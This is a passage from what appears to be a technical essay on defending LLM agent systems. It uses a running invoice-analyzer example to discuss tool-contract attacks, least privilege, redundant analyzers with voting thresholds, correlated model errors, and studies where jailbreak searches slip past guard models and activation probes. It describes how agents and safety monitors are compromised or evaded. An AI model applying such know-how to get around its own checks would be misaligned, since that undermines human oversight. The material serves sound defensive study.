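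| Attack | No defense | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False shortcut in a contract signed by the attacker | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Undeserved authorization in a contract with a trusted signature | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct contract, but the tool produces an undeclared effect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The researchers then let the attacker search through 256 combinations of changes for each of eight high-risk tools. Without the runtime check, the attacker succeeded with seven of the tools. The user could legitimately authorize the eighth, so reaching it didn't count as a successful attack. With all three levels of ContractGuard, no combination worked. Tests with six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-OSS-120B, matched the simulation. The attack through undeclared effects succeeded in 88% of trials without ContractGuard and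 in none with all three levels.

These results depend on a reference copy that the attacker can't change. The researchers call this copy a trusted attestation, but it is a signed description of what a tool should do, not a measurement of a running machine. If an attacker replaces it, ContractGuard provides no protection, because it will restore contracts to the attacker's version.

The runtime check also acts only after the tool has run. If the tool has sent an email or transferred money, discarding that effect from the agent's records prevents it from unlocking further tools but doesn't undo it. The simulation also favors the defense because a tool can affect its surroundings only by changing variables that ContractGuard can see. A real mail filter could copy account numbers to a stranger without recording this in those variables.

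ContractGuard wouldn't catch the invoice analyzer's false label either. Its runtime check looks for undeclared kinds of effect, and the analyzer's contract declares that it produces a label. The check can't determine whether that label is true.

### Limits on a component's access

If a check may come too late, it is safer to make the harmful action impossible. Security engineers do this by applying *least privilege*, which means giving a component only the access it needs for its task. The malicious Trivy scanner, itself a safety component, could collect passwords and access tokens because it ran in environments that contained them. A scanner in a separate environment, with no secrets and no outside connections, could still have reported false results, but it would have had little to steal.

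*When Good Components Go Bad* (Abate, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2018) shows how to work out what such separation protects. It describes a program with three components: a reader that receives and interprets requests, a processor that computes the results and writes them out, and a validator that reports to the processor whether a result is valid. The programmers want every output to be valid and to answer a request that the program actually received.

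Suppose a malformed request exploits a bug in the reader and gives an attacker control of it. The attacker can now invent requests, so some outputs will answer requests that nobody sent. But the processor still consults the validator, so every output is still valid. If the attacker takes over the processor instead, outputs can be both unrequested and invalid, because the processor can write anything without consulting the validator. Abate and colleagues conclude that the processor is a single point of failure. They recommend splitting such a component, narrowing its interface or making its code more robust.

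This reasoning works only if the components are isolated from each other. For a small programming language, Abate and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that their compiler, running on an idealized machine, confines a compromised component to what its interface allows. Even then, the component can send malformed data to its neighbors or cause them to misuse their own access, which security researchers call a *confused deputy* attack. A compromised invoice analyzer has no access to the bank, but it causes the payment rule to misuse its bank access whenever it labels a forgery "trusted".

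The company can make the analyzer's interface very narrow, because the analyzer only needs to read one document and the supplier list and return one of two words. It doesn't need to write to the list, keep files or connect to the internet. If the company starts a fresh copy for each document, an invoice that takes over the analyzer can't affect the next document's label. These limits largely remove the risk of a compromised analyzer misusing its access. An analyzer that relies on a hosted model is harder to confine, because it could send confidential data along with its requests.

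The mail filter has to read account numbers to remove them. The company can deny it a network connection and pass its output through the checking program, but a compromised filter can still leak an account number by leaving it in a message to an accomplice. The reference IDs in Ma and Schmid's system reduce this risk. If the agent receives IDs instead of account numbers, it can't put the numbers into its messages, and the filter has less to remove. In a small test without reference IDs, protected data leaked through messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacks, compared with none in the full system. The gateway that hands out the IDs then needs strong protection, because it handles all the protected data.

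Restricting what the label can authorize is at least as important as restricting the analyzer's access. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* limits the authority of information that an agent takes from untrusted text. For example, trusted code can validate a file path from an error log and release it for use in one field. The path can then determine which file the agent edits, but not which tool it uses or whether a change is marked as approved.

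The invoice company could similarly let the label "trusted" decide only whether the clerk reviews an invoice. The payment rule would take the account number from the supplier records, not the invoice. A forger who imitates a real supplier would then gain nothing from a false label, because the money would go to that supplier's own account. When a supplier changes banks, a clerk would have to confirm the new account number, preferably by calling a phone number the company already has. This adds some work, but it blocks the forger's simplest way of getting the money, even if the analyzer is no more reliable than before.

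Limits on payment amounts can contain the remaining damage. In one of Zheng and Yang's examples, an amount taken from an outside document can be at most $200, and a separate limit for the whole task caps the payment at $10,000. If the company pays no more than $20,000 a day without review, an adversary who controls the analyzer could steal at most that much for each day the compromise goes unnoticed. The payment rule must enforce this limit, because a limit inside the analyzer would fail with it.

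Broad permissions weaken all of this. In one benchmark, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded against Ma and Schmid's uncompromised system, and all four used actions that the policy allowed. In three, the attacker chose the target of a permitted kind of action. A rule that allows "payments to approved suppliers" has the same problem if one of those suppliers is dishonest. That supplier could work with whoever controls the analyzer and send inflated invoices below the daily limit. The sender, account number and label would all look normal, and only someone who compared the invoice with the company's order would notice the overcharge.

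## Adding independent analyzers and combining their verdicts

If the company can't check a "trusted" label directly, it can have another analyzer label the same invoice. This helps only if whoever compromised or misled the first analyzer is unlikely to have done the same to the other. An additional analyzer chosen to meet this condition is called an *independent analyzer*. The same idea works unusually well for compilers, but most of the reasons it works there don't apply to checking whether an invoice is genuine.

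### Checking one compiler with another

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a file that a machine can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler that deliberately mistranslates certain programs. In *Trojan horses*, LeFebvre (1985) quotes the passage about the compiler's target, the Unix program that checks passwords at login. The altered compiler can also recognize its own source code and insert the alteration into every new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the source, and a reviewer who reads all of it will not find the alteration.

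Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the attack to an Air Force evaluation of 1974 and presents a way to detect it. Suppose a supplier delivers a compiler file *A* and its supposed source code. The supplier also delivers the source code of the parent compiler that produced *A*. The company needs one more thing, a compiler *T* from somewhere else, and then takes three steps:

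1. It compiles the parent's source code with *T*, which gives a new parent compiler *P′*.
2. It compiles the source code of *A* with *P′*, which gives a file *A′*.
3. It compares *A′* with *A*, bit for bit.

*T* may generate different machine code from the supplier's tools, so *P′* may look nothing like the original parent. But both versions of the parent are compiled from the same source code, so they should translate the source of *A* into the same file. If *A* contains a trap door that is missing from its source, *A′* will differ from *A* unless *T* inserts the same trap door. To avoid detection, an attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

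Wheeler proves that, under stated assumptions, a match means that *A* corresponds to its source code. The dissertation demonstrates the method on four compilers, including a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, which is widely used in industry. A match makes reading the source worthwhile again, though the source itself may still be harmful. A mismatch can have innocent causes, such as a timestamp in the file.

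### Why exact comparison doesn't work for verdicts

Two honest compilations of the same source should give identical files. Two honest analyzers of free text will sometimes disagree. Suppose each wrongly objects to 2% of genuine invoices, and their errors are independent. They will then disagree on

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92%

of genuine invoices, or 392 in every 10,000. If a compromised analyzer approves one forgery and an honest one objects, that adds a single disagreement to the 392.

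Agreement between two analyzers is also weaker evidence than a match between two compiler files. Compiler files can be millions of bits long, so they won't match by accident. The analyzers choose between the same two words, so they agree most of the time whether or not someone has compromised one of them. A match between compiler files also covers everything the compiler will do later, while a match between labels covers only one invoice.

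The company could use Wheeler's method on the analyzer's ordinary program code, but not on the model's weights, because they come from training rather than a compiler. Even if the company could repeat the training exactly, poisoned data would produce the same backdoor. The company therefore has to compare the analyzers' verdicts on each invoice and decide what to do when they differ.

### How many objections should block an invoice

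Suppose *n* analyzers read each invoice, and the payment rule blocks the invoice, holding it for the clerk, if at least *t* analyzers object. Suppose also that an adversary controls *f* of the analyzers and that the honest ones are always right.

To get a forgery paid, the adversary keeps the compromised analyzers silent. The *n* − *f* honest analyzers all object, so the payment rule still blocks the forgery if *n* − *f* ≥ *t*, which means

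*f* ≤ *n* − *t*

To stop a genuine payment, the adversary makes the compromised analyzers object. No honest analyzer joins them, so the payment goes through if their number is below the threshold:

*f* ≤ *t* − 1

An adversary can switch between these attacks from one invoice to the next. To withstand both, the company needs a threshold that is at least *f* + 1 and at most *n* − *f*. Such a threshold exists only if *f* + 1 ≤ *n* − *f*, or

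*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1

Two analyzers are therefore not enough to withstand one compromise of either kind. With three, the company can choose among these rules:

| Objections needed to block | Silent compromised analyzers tolerated | Always-objecting compromised analyzers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 2 |

The case for majority vote depends heavily on the assumption that honest analyzers make no mistakes. Under that assumption, it seems the natural choice because it is the only rule that tolerates one compromised analyzer of either kind.

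### Three analyzers that make mistakes

Now suppose that each honest analyzer misses 5% of forgeries and wrongly objects to 2% of genuine invoices, and that the errors are independent. If any one analyzer may block, a forgery gets through only when all three miss it:

0.05³ = 0.0125%

If one analyzer is compromised and stays silent, the other two both have to miss it:

0.05² = 0.25%

Under majority vote, a forgery gets through when at least two of the three miss it:

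3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

With one silent compromised analyzer, the majority rule needs an objection from both of the others, so a miss by either is enough:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

That is almost twice the miss rate of one honest analyzer working alone. The voting rule does tolerate one silent member, as the inequality implies, but an ordinary mistake by either of the remaining two then lets the forgery through.

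Majority vote therefore gives much less protection against a false "trusted" label than its name suggests. A single analyzer would not necessarily be better, because the company doesn't know which of the three is compromised. If it had chosen that one, it would pay every forgery the adversary wanted paid.

Letting any one analyzer block has a price, because the false objections add up too. A genuine invoice gets through only if all three accept it, so the rule blocks

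1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

of genuine invoices. Majority vote blocks

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

For a company with 10,000 genuine invoices a month, that is 588 held invoices instead of 12. At five minutes each, the clerk would spend about 49 hours checking them instead of one. If there are also ten forgeries that month, only about one in sixty held invoices is a forgery. A clerk who has just cleared fifty genuine invoices may check the next one less carefully.

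A compromised analyzer that always objects widens the difference. If any one analyzer can block a payment, the compromised one stops every payment. Under majority vote, it can block a genuine invoice only when an honest analyzer also objects by mistake, which happens for about 4% of genuine invoices.

More analyzers ease the trade-off. The table adds a rule that requires two objections out of five.

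| Rule | Misses, all honest | Misses, one silent and compromised | False blocks, all honest | False blocks, one always objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyzer alone | 5% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.0125% | 0.25% | 5.9% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 9.75% | 0.12% | 4.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 0.048% | 0.38% | 7.8% |

A rule that blocks a payment when at least two of five analyzers flag it misses fewer forgeries than either rule for three analyzers, and one compromised analyzer can't stop all payments. But the company has to find and run five analyzers that an adversary is unlikely to compromise together.

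All of these figures come from multiplying error rates, which is valid only if the analyzers' errors are independent. Implementing the analyzers separately doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two separately written checkers could both accept a payment request with a required field missing, a flaw that their agreement on the archived tests had not revealed.

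### What to do when the analyzers disagree

The payment rule needs to cover the case where two analyzers accept an invoice and one rejects it. It can refuse the invoice, send it to a person, or act on the stricter label.

Refusal is the simplest option and needs no staff. It suits actions that the agent can easily retry or do without, such as opening a web page. With invoices, some real suppliers don't get paid and have to complain, and anyone who controls one analyzer can block payments at will.

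Acting on the stricter label is useful when labels have degrees. Suppose the company adds a label between "trusted" and "untrusted", for which the payment rule allows at most $200 without review. If one analyzer returns "trusted" and another returns the middle label, the $200 limit applies. A compromised analyzer can then lower an invoice's label but can't raise it above the lowest label returned by the uncompromised analyzers.

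Mail filters can follow the same principle. Each filter receives the original message and lists the passages it would remove, and a short program removes everything on any list. An account number then leaks only if every filter misses it. Each filter needs the original because a compromised filter placed ahead of the others could spell out the digits in words before the other filters see the message. A compromised filter can still block a message by listing all of it, just as a compromised analyzer can when any one analyzer may block.

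Human review is the best of the three for a doubtful invoice, because the clerk can see evidence the analyzers didn't have, such as the original order. But it also gives the adversary a new target, the clerk, whom a compromised analyzer can flood with objections. The company can limit this by using two thresholds. The payment rule is then to pay the invoice if no analyzer objects, send it to the clerk if one does, and reject it if two or three do. With the error rates above, the results are as follows.

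| | Paid at once | Sent to the clerk | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice, all analyzers honest | 94.1% | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| Genuine invoice, one analyzer always objects | 0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Forgery, all analyzers honest | 0.0125% | 0.71% | 99.3% |
| Forgery, one analyzer silent | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.3% |

One compromised analyzer can still delay every payment, but it can't get most of them rejected. If it stays silent instead, the clerk now decides the 9.5% of forgeries that majority vote would have paid because only one honest analyzer objected. The main concern is therefore how many of these forgeries the clerk approves.

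An analyzer may also return no label because it has crashed or run out of time. If the payment rule treats a missing label as "no objection", an adversary can disable an honest analyzer instead of deceiving it. If the rule treats a missing label as an objection, a crash has the same effect as a hostile vote. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between a request that a check has shown to be invalid and one for which necessary evidence is unavailable. Neither may go ahead, but the log should record them differently. For the invoice company, a run of missing labels points to a fault in the analyzer or an attack on it, while a run of objections may point to a forger.

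Records of disagreement between analyzers can help identify a compromised one after the fact. An uncompromised analyzer that misses 5% of forgeries would miss three given forgeries about once in 8,000 times, if the misses are independent. If the clerk confirms three forgeries that the same analyzer accepted, the company has good reason to take it out of service. The pattern doesn't prove compromise, because a forger may have found wording that this analyzer misreads. An adversary who uses a compromised analyzer only once leaves no such pattern.

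### What corroboration cost in a security-testing tool

Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, measured these trade-offs in software that attacks a web service on behalf of the service's owner and reports which attacks worked. The software marks a finding "confirmed" when one of its checks detects the expected effect. Several checks read text the service returns, so an attacker who controls the response can forge a confirmation. The attacker wants the "confirmed" label here, just as the attacker in the invoice example wants the "trusted" label.

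The original rule confirmed a finding after one positive check. The attack succeeded on 97% of manipulated evidence, and three well-placed characters could be enough. Fujiyama and Shamim then wrote a stricter rule that confirms a finding if the evidence comes through a channel the attacker can't write to, or if two checks support it. One such channel is a signal that the tested server sends directly to the tester's machine.

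Across 1,932 manipulated cases, the stricter rule reduced the attack's success from 97% to 0%. But *sensitivity*, the share of real findings that the rule confirms, fell from 100% to 18% on 39 findings from actual scans. Each of those findings had set off only one check, so there was usually nothing to corroborate it. Sensitivity stayed at 100% on five hand-constructed findings, so a test on those alone would have missed the drop.

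The comparison is a little unfair to the stricter rule. The 39 findings count as real because the tool's own checks had confirmed them, so the original rule was bound to score 100%. Fujiyama and Shamim acknowledge that these labels come from mechanisms they have shown to be forgeable. Also, 84% of the evidence came from a single application. The size of the drop may not carry over to other tools, but the cause probably will. Requiring corroboration avoids rejecting many genuine findings only where such findings normally produce more than one sign that they are real.

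Their alternative is a three-way verdict. The tool confirms what the stricter rule confirms and *escalates* the other suspicious findings to an analyst, along with the test that would settle each one. The attack still never succeeded, and no real finding was lost. The tool escalated 97% of the manipulated evidence and none of the unmanipulated evidence that contained nothing to find. The analyst also has to deal with the 82% of real findings that the stricter rule doesn't confirm, though that is still much better than losing them. Fujiyama and Shamim are therefore too generous when they conclude that the extra work arises only under attack.

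Adding corroborating signals does little if the attacker writes all of them. One of the tool's checks for database attacks required three conditions at once. In 58% of cases, two of the conditions already held, and the attacker could satisfy the third by choosing a single status code. An attacker who controlled three fields could satisfy the check in every case. For the invoice company, a matching letterhead and a plausible invoice number are similarly weak evidence, because the forger supplies both. An order in the company's own records is better evidence if the forger can't edit those records.

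### Panels of language models

Fujiyama and Shamim also had language models judge the findings, both individually and as a panel of six that decided by majority vote. The table gives sensitivity on the 31 findings that every model judged, and the attack's average success over a range of attacker effort.

| | Real findings confirmed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 100% | 97% |
| Most easily fooled single model | 97% | 29% |
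| Most robust single model | 61% | 0% |
| Majority of six models | 55% | 6% |
| Original rule, then the panel | 100% | 99% |

The panel did worse than the most robust single model in both columns. A majority vote confirms a real finding only if several models recognize it, so weaker models can outvote the one that gets it right. But nobody could have relied on knowing in advance which model would be the most robust, and a panel protects against choosing the worst one.

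The last row shows how a combination can be less secure than either of its parts. The combination confirmed a finding if either the rule or the panel did, so the attacker only had to fool whichever was easier. Blocking an invoice only when every analyzer objects works the same way. When Fujiyama and Shamim required the rule and the panel to agree instead, the combination resisted forgery better but confirmed none of the real findings.

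The verdicts also depended on which models were on the panel. Replacing members changed the verdict on 6 of 34 cases, while asking the same panel again changed only 0.3% of its verdicts. A company that tests a panel of analyzers therefore has to repeat the test whenever it replaces one, and should record the exact membership in the binding. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the rates may well differ for current frontier models.

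### Results for stacked guard models

*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports a more favorable result for a system that applies a safety classifier and then a panel of judges. The classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it would rank a random attack above a random harmless input 94% of the time. With the judges, the system flagged fewer harmless inputs at settings that catch most attacks, and its average F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91. AUROC and F₁ measure different things, so comparing these scores doesn't show how much the judges added. The test also used a fixed set of examples, not an attacker who adapts to the defense.

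Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, protected Vicuna-7B, an older open language model, with seven safeguards and tried to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. The attackers knew which defense they faced. The safeguards were a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two filters that look for unusual text, two *probes* that read Vicuna's internal activations, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that queries Vicuna with several garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

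Their main attack places a series of fluent sentences before the harmful request and improves the series over 30 rounds of selection and mutation. Without safeguards, it succeeded on 74% of requests. Used alone, the guard model reduced this to 3%, and the garbled copies reduced it to 65%. None of the other five safeguards made a measurable difference. One of the probes had separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 in ordinary testing, but it blocked none of the attack prompts because the attack had shifted them into the range the probe treats as harmless.

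So one of the stack's seven members provided most of the protection against this attack. If an adversary controlled the guard model, the remaining six might stop little, although an attack that gets past all six at once may be harder to find than one that gets past each separately. The guard model's 3% was also specific to one kind of attack. When another language model rewrote the prompts, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, 19% of requests got through.

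The stack also refused many harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the two filters and the two probes to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but that rate did not carry over to other collections of harmless text. They combined separate measurements of all seven safeguards on harmless test prompts and predicted that the stack would refuse 60%, but the assembled stack refused 83%. The safeguards run in sequence, and one that alters the prompt changes what the next one reads. The calculation for three invoice analyzers avoids the sequence problem because each analyzer receives the original document, but it still assumes that the 2% false-objection rate holds for the invoices the company receives. Only a test of the assembled system on those invoices can confirm that.

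### Splitting a computation is not redundancy

Voting protects the verdict but not the document's confidentiality, because every additional analyzer reads the invoices and any one of them can leak what it reads. Ma and Schmid offer an optional design for keeping a request secret from the component that judges it. The design replaces SecureClaw's single policy engine with two evaluators.

The two evaluators use cryptographic methods to look up the policy and compute the decision jointly. Each ends up with a *share*, a piece of the answer that reveals nothing by itself. The executor, which carries out approved actions, refuses a request unless it has a signed contribution from each evaluator. This requirement can make the pair look like a double check, but neither evaluator judges the whole request.

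The simplest form of secret sharing illustrates the consequence. Let *y* be 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and let the evaluators hold two random-looking bits with

*y* = *s*₀ ⊕ *s*₁

where ⊕ gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither bit alone reveals *y*. But if one evaluator flips its bit, *y* flips as well, whatever the honest evaluator does. SecureClaw's protocol is more elaborate, but Ma and Schmid state that it has this weakness. One malicious evaluator can send an incorrectly computed share with a valid authentication code, and control over actions is then no longer guaranteed. Their privacy proof assumes that both evaluators follow the protocol and don't pool what they learn.

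The split design therefore protects the integrity of the decision less well than a single engine. If each evaluator independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, a single engine fails with a probability of 1% and the split pair with a probability of almost 2%, because compromising either evaluator is enough. Two complete policy engines that both have to approve would approve a forbidden request only if both were compromised, a 0.01% chance. But each would see the full request, so the chance of a leak would rise to almost 2%.

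The split is also slower. In local tests, the paired evaluation averaged 149 milliseconds, compared with 15 for a single engine that reads the request in plaintext. The delay may be acceptable for the sake of privacy, but an operator who wants protection against a false approval needs a separate safeguard.

### Replicating the component that counts the votes

Three analyzers are of little use if an adversary controls the payment rule that counts their objections. The company could run several copies of the payment rule and have the bank pay only when enough of them sign. This is harder than adding analyzers, because an analyzer only has to report its own label, while the copies have to agree on a shared history. Suppose two payments of $15,000 arrive together and the $20,000 daily limit leaves room for only one. If some copies approve one payment and some approve the other, the company may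 pay both.

A compromised copy can cause this deliberately by signing both decisions, which is called *equivocation*. To prevent it, any two groups of copies large enough to authorize a payment must have an honest copy in common, because an honest copy won't sign two conflicting decisions. The company also can't wait for all *n* copies, since *f* compromised ones may never answer, so a group of *n* − *f* has to be enough. Two such groups share at least *n* − 2*f* copies, of which *f* may be compromised. The overlap is certain to include an honest copy only if *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or

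*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Tolerating one compromised copy therefore takes four copies of the payment rule, although three analyzers were enough for the vote.

Systems that control AI agents have mostly not taken this step. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) presents a design in which a gateway authorizes each of an agent's actions and a recorder keeps a signed history. The paper proves that a valid record implies authorized behavior unless the cryptography is broken or the deployment fails in specified ways. The proof assumes one logical gateway with an uncompromised signing key. The paper leaves to future work what a gateway whose decisions need signatures from several copies would require, which includes certificates showing that enough copies agreed, a way to handle equivocation and changes of leader, and a proof that the whole protocol is safe when some copies are malicious.

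The invoice company may do better to keep a single payment rule and make it very small. Comparing a count of objections with a threshold takes only a few lines of code, which a reviewer can check completely.

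## How independent the analyzers are

If three invoice analyzers each miss 5% of forgeries and their errors are independent, all three will miss a given forgery only 0.0125% of the time. If their errors aren't independent, the company can suffer a *common-mode failure*, in which several components fail at once from a shared cause.

Several analyzers can miss the same forgery without any tampering, because some forgeries are harder to recognize than others, and one that misleads an honest analyzer may well mislead the next. Such misses are *shared errors*. In a *joint compromise*, one adversary controls several analyzers through something they have in common, such as an administrator's password. Tests on sample forgeries can reveal shared errors, but they are no better at exposing a joint compromise than at exposing a single compromised analyzer. To judge the risk of a joint compromise, the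 company has to examine who controls each analyzer and anything the analyzers share.

### What one adversary can compromise together

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a security company's preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a way to do this. It puts components in the same *trust domain* if they share administration, update authority, keys or organizational control, even if they run on separate machines. The analyst then looks for the smallest group of domains that could together cause a particular action.

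The search must include unusual powers, such as updates and account recovery. In Wu and colleagues' model of their own company's protocol, the ordinary route to a protected action needs five domains, but a route that replaces certificates needs only three. For the invoice company, the action is paying a forged invoice, and the main concern is whether any single domain can cause it. The analyzers may share more than one would expect from their separate names.

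| What the analyzers share | How one adversary could use it |
|---|---|
| Base model | A backdoor in the downloaded weights may survive in every analyzer built on them. |
| Training data | Poisoned examples in a public dataset can teach the same trigger to models from different developers. |
| Vendor | One dishonest employee can alter several products. |
| Host | An administrator can replace all the analyzers. If TEEs protect them, a flaw in that type of processor affects them all. |
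| Credentials | One stolen password gives access to every analyzer. |
| Update channel | One malicious release reaches every analyzer that installs it. |
| Input feed | Whoever controls the program that extracts an invoice's text can give every analyzer a harmless version. |

Buying from three vendors doesn't remove all of these. If each vendor's product calls its language model through the same open-source gateway, all three depend on that gateway's update channel. The LiteLLM incident of March 2026 shows how quickly a malicious release can spread. Three unrelated analyzers can also use the same list of approved suppliers, so an adversary who adds a forger to that list doesn't need to compromise any of the analyzers.

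A small shared risk can outweigh everything gained from redundancy. Suppose an adversary has a 1% chance per year of compromising each analyzer separately. The chance of compromising all three this way is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the adversary also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing a password that opens all three, the total is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.1%

These figures are invented, but almost any realistic ones would lead to a similar result. Nearly all the risk comes from the shared password, so adding a fourth analyzer behind it would hardly change the risk.

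The payment rule is also a shared point of failure, because it combines the three verdicts. Wu and colleagues point out that a second component adds no separation if one party can alter its rule, supply all the inputs it accepts, disable it or route around it. An adversary could use any of these methods against the payment rule:

- Raise the number of objections needed to block an invoice above three.
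- Register three false analyzers, whose labels the rule will then accept.
- Shut the rule down, if the company pays invoices by another route during an outage.
- Take the bank credentials and pay the forger directly.

Someone with the authority to replace the payment rule can get around it, even if the rule is short enough to review completely. The company could require two people with separate accounts to approve any change to the rule or to its list of analyzers. Neither should administer the system that records the approvals, because an administrator could forge the other person's approval.

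### Why separately built analyzers make the same mistakes

Researchers studied shared errors earlier in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. The method's supporters hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why this hope is usually too optimistic. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program, and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion whose program would fail on input *x*. For the invoice company, θ(*x*) is the chance that an analyzer picked at random from those it might have bought misses forgery *x*.

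Suppose the company picks two analyzers independently. For one particular forgery, the chance that both miss it is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all forgeries, this is

*P*(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over forgeries and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between them. The term (E[θ])² is what multiplying the miss rates gives. The variance can't be negative, so on average the pair never does better than that. It does equally well only if every forgery is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. A low miss rate doesn't make errors independent, because a few very hard cases among many easy ones still produce variance.

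For example, suppose each analyzer has a 50% chance of missing a forgery from the hardest tenth and never misses any other. Its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Independence predicts that two analyzers will both miss 0.25% of forgeries. The correct figure is

0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%

which is ten times as high. The variance, 2.25%, accounts for the difference. A forger who knows which forgeries are hard will send only those, and both analyzers will then miss 25% of them.

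| | If misses were independent | Hard tenth, ordinary mix of forgeries | Hard tenth, forger sends only hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyzer | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Two, either may block | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Three, any one may block | 0.0125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| Three, majority vote | 0.725% | 5% | 50% |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where a majority vote among three honest analyzers is no better than a single analyzer, because on a hard forgery the majority is as likely to be wrong as any one member. If each analyzer had a 60% chance of missing a hard forgery, voting would make things worse. One analyzer would miss 6% of all forgeries, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of five 6.8%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect for any set of inputs on which more than half of the possible programs fail.

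In less extreme cases, redundancy still helps considerably. For one plausible distribution, in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, they calculated that using five programs would reduce the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude. If the programs failed independently, the reduction would be more than five orders of magnitude. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. They had to invent this distribution because nobody had measured a real one.

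The formula describes an average over analyzers chosen at random. A company that deliberately builds its two analyzers by different methods can do better, because each method has its own θ:

*P*(both miss) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is negative if the forgeries that are hard for one analyzer tend to be easy for the other. For example, if each analyzer misses half the forgeries in a different tenth of the set and catches all the others, they never both miss the same forgery.

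### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. They gave one specification to graduate and senior students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program.

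The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

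Some programmers at different universities made the same mistake of overlooking one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. This caused one program to fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Other shared failures occurred because the same unusual inputs triggered faults that looked unrelated. Checking two analyzers for identical bugs would therefore not be enough to show that they fail on different inputs.

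The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were written in a casual classroom process, were tested too little and addressed too small a problem. They said their own later study of six programs, written under stricter rules, found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, which the UCLA study had not tested. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed so many details that it left little room for different designs. Their strongest evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Its development method was close to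 UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in the analysis.

Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but the NASA result is good evidence against the objection about method. Stricter development could still affect shared errors, and neither side had run a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless. In their experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average and a group of three on 0.004%, a 17-fold improvement. Multiplying the individual rates, however, would have predicted about 0.0001%.

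*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the later evidence and reaches a similar view. Using different versions clearly makes a system somewhat more reliable, but researchers disagree about how much, and the gain in a particular system is hard to measure.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models may have more in common than the students' programs did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same answer.

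On the Hugging Face questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers had allowed for these similarities. On HELM, their regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. A buyer who picks the most accurate model from each of two companies may therefore get less diversity than they would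 expect from using different companies.

Models from different companies can also be more closely connected than they appear. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. The cause is unclear, but a company that wanted independent analyzers would need to ask both vendors what their models were built on.

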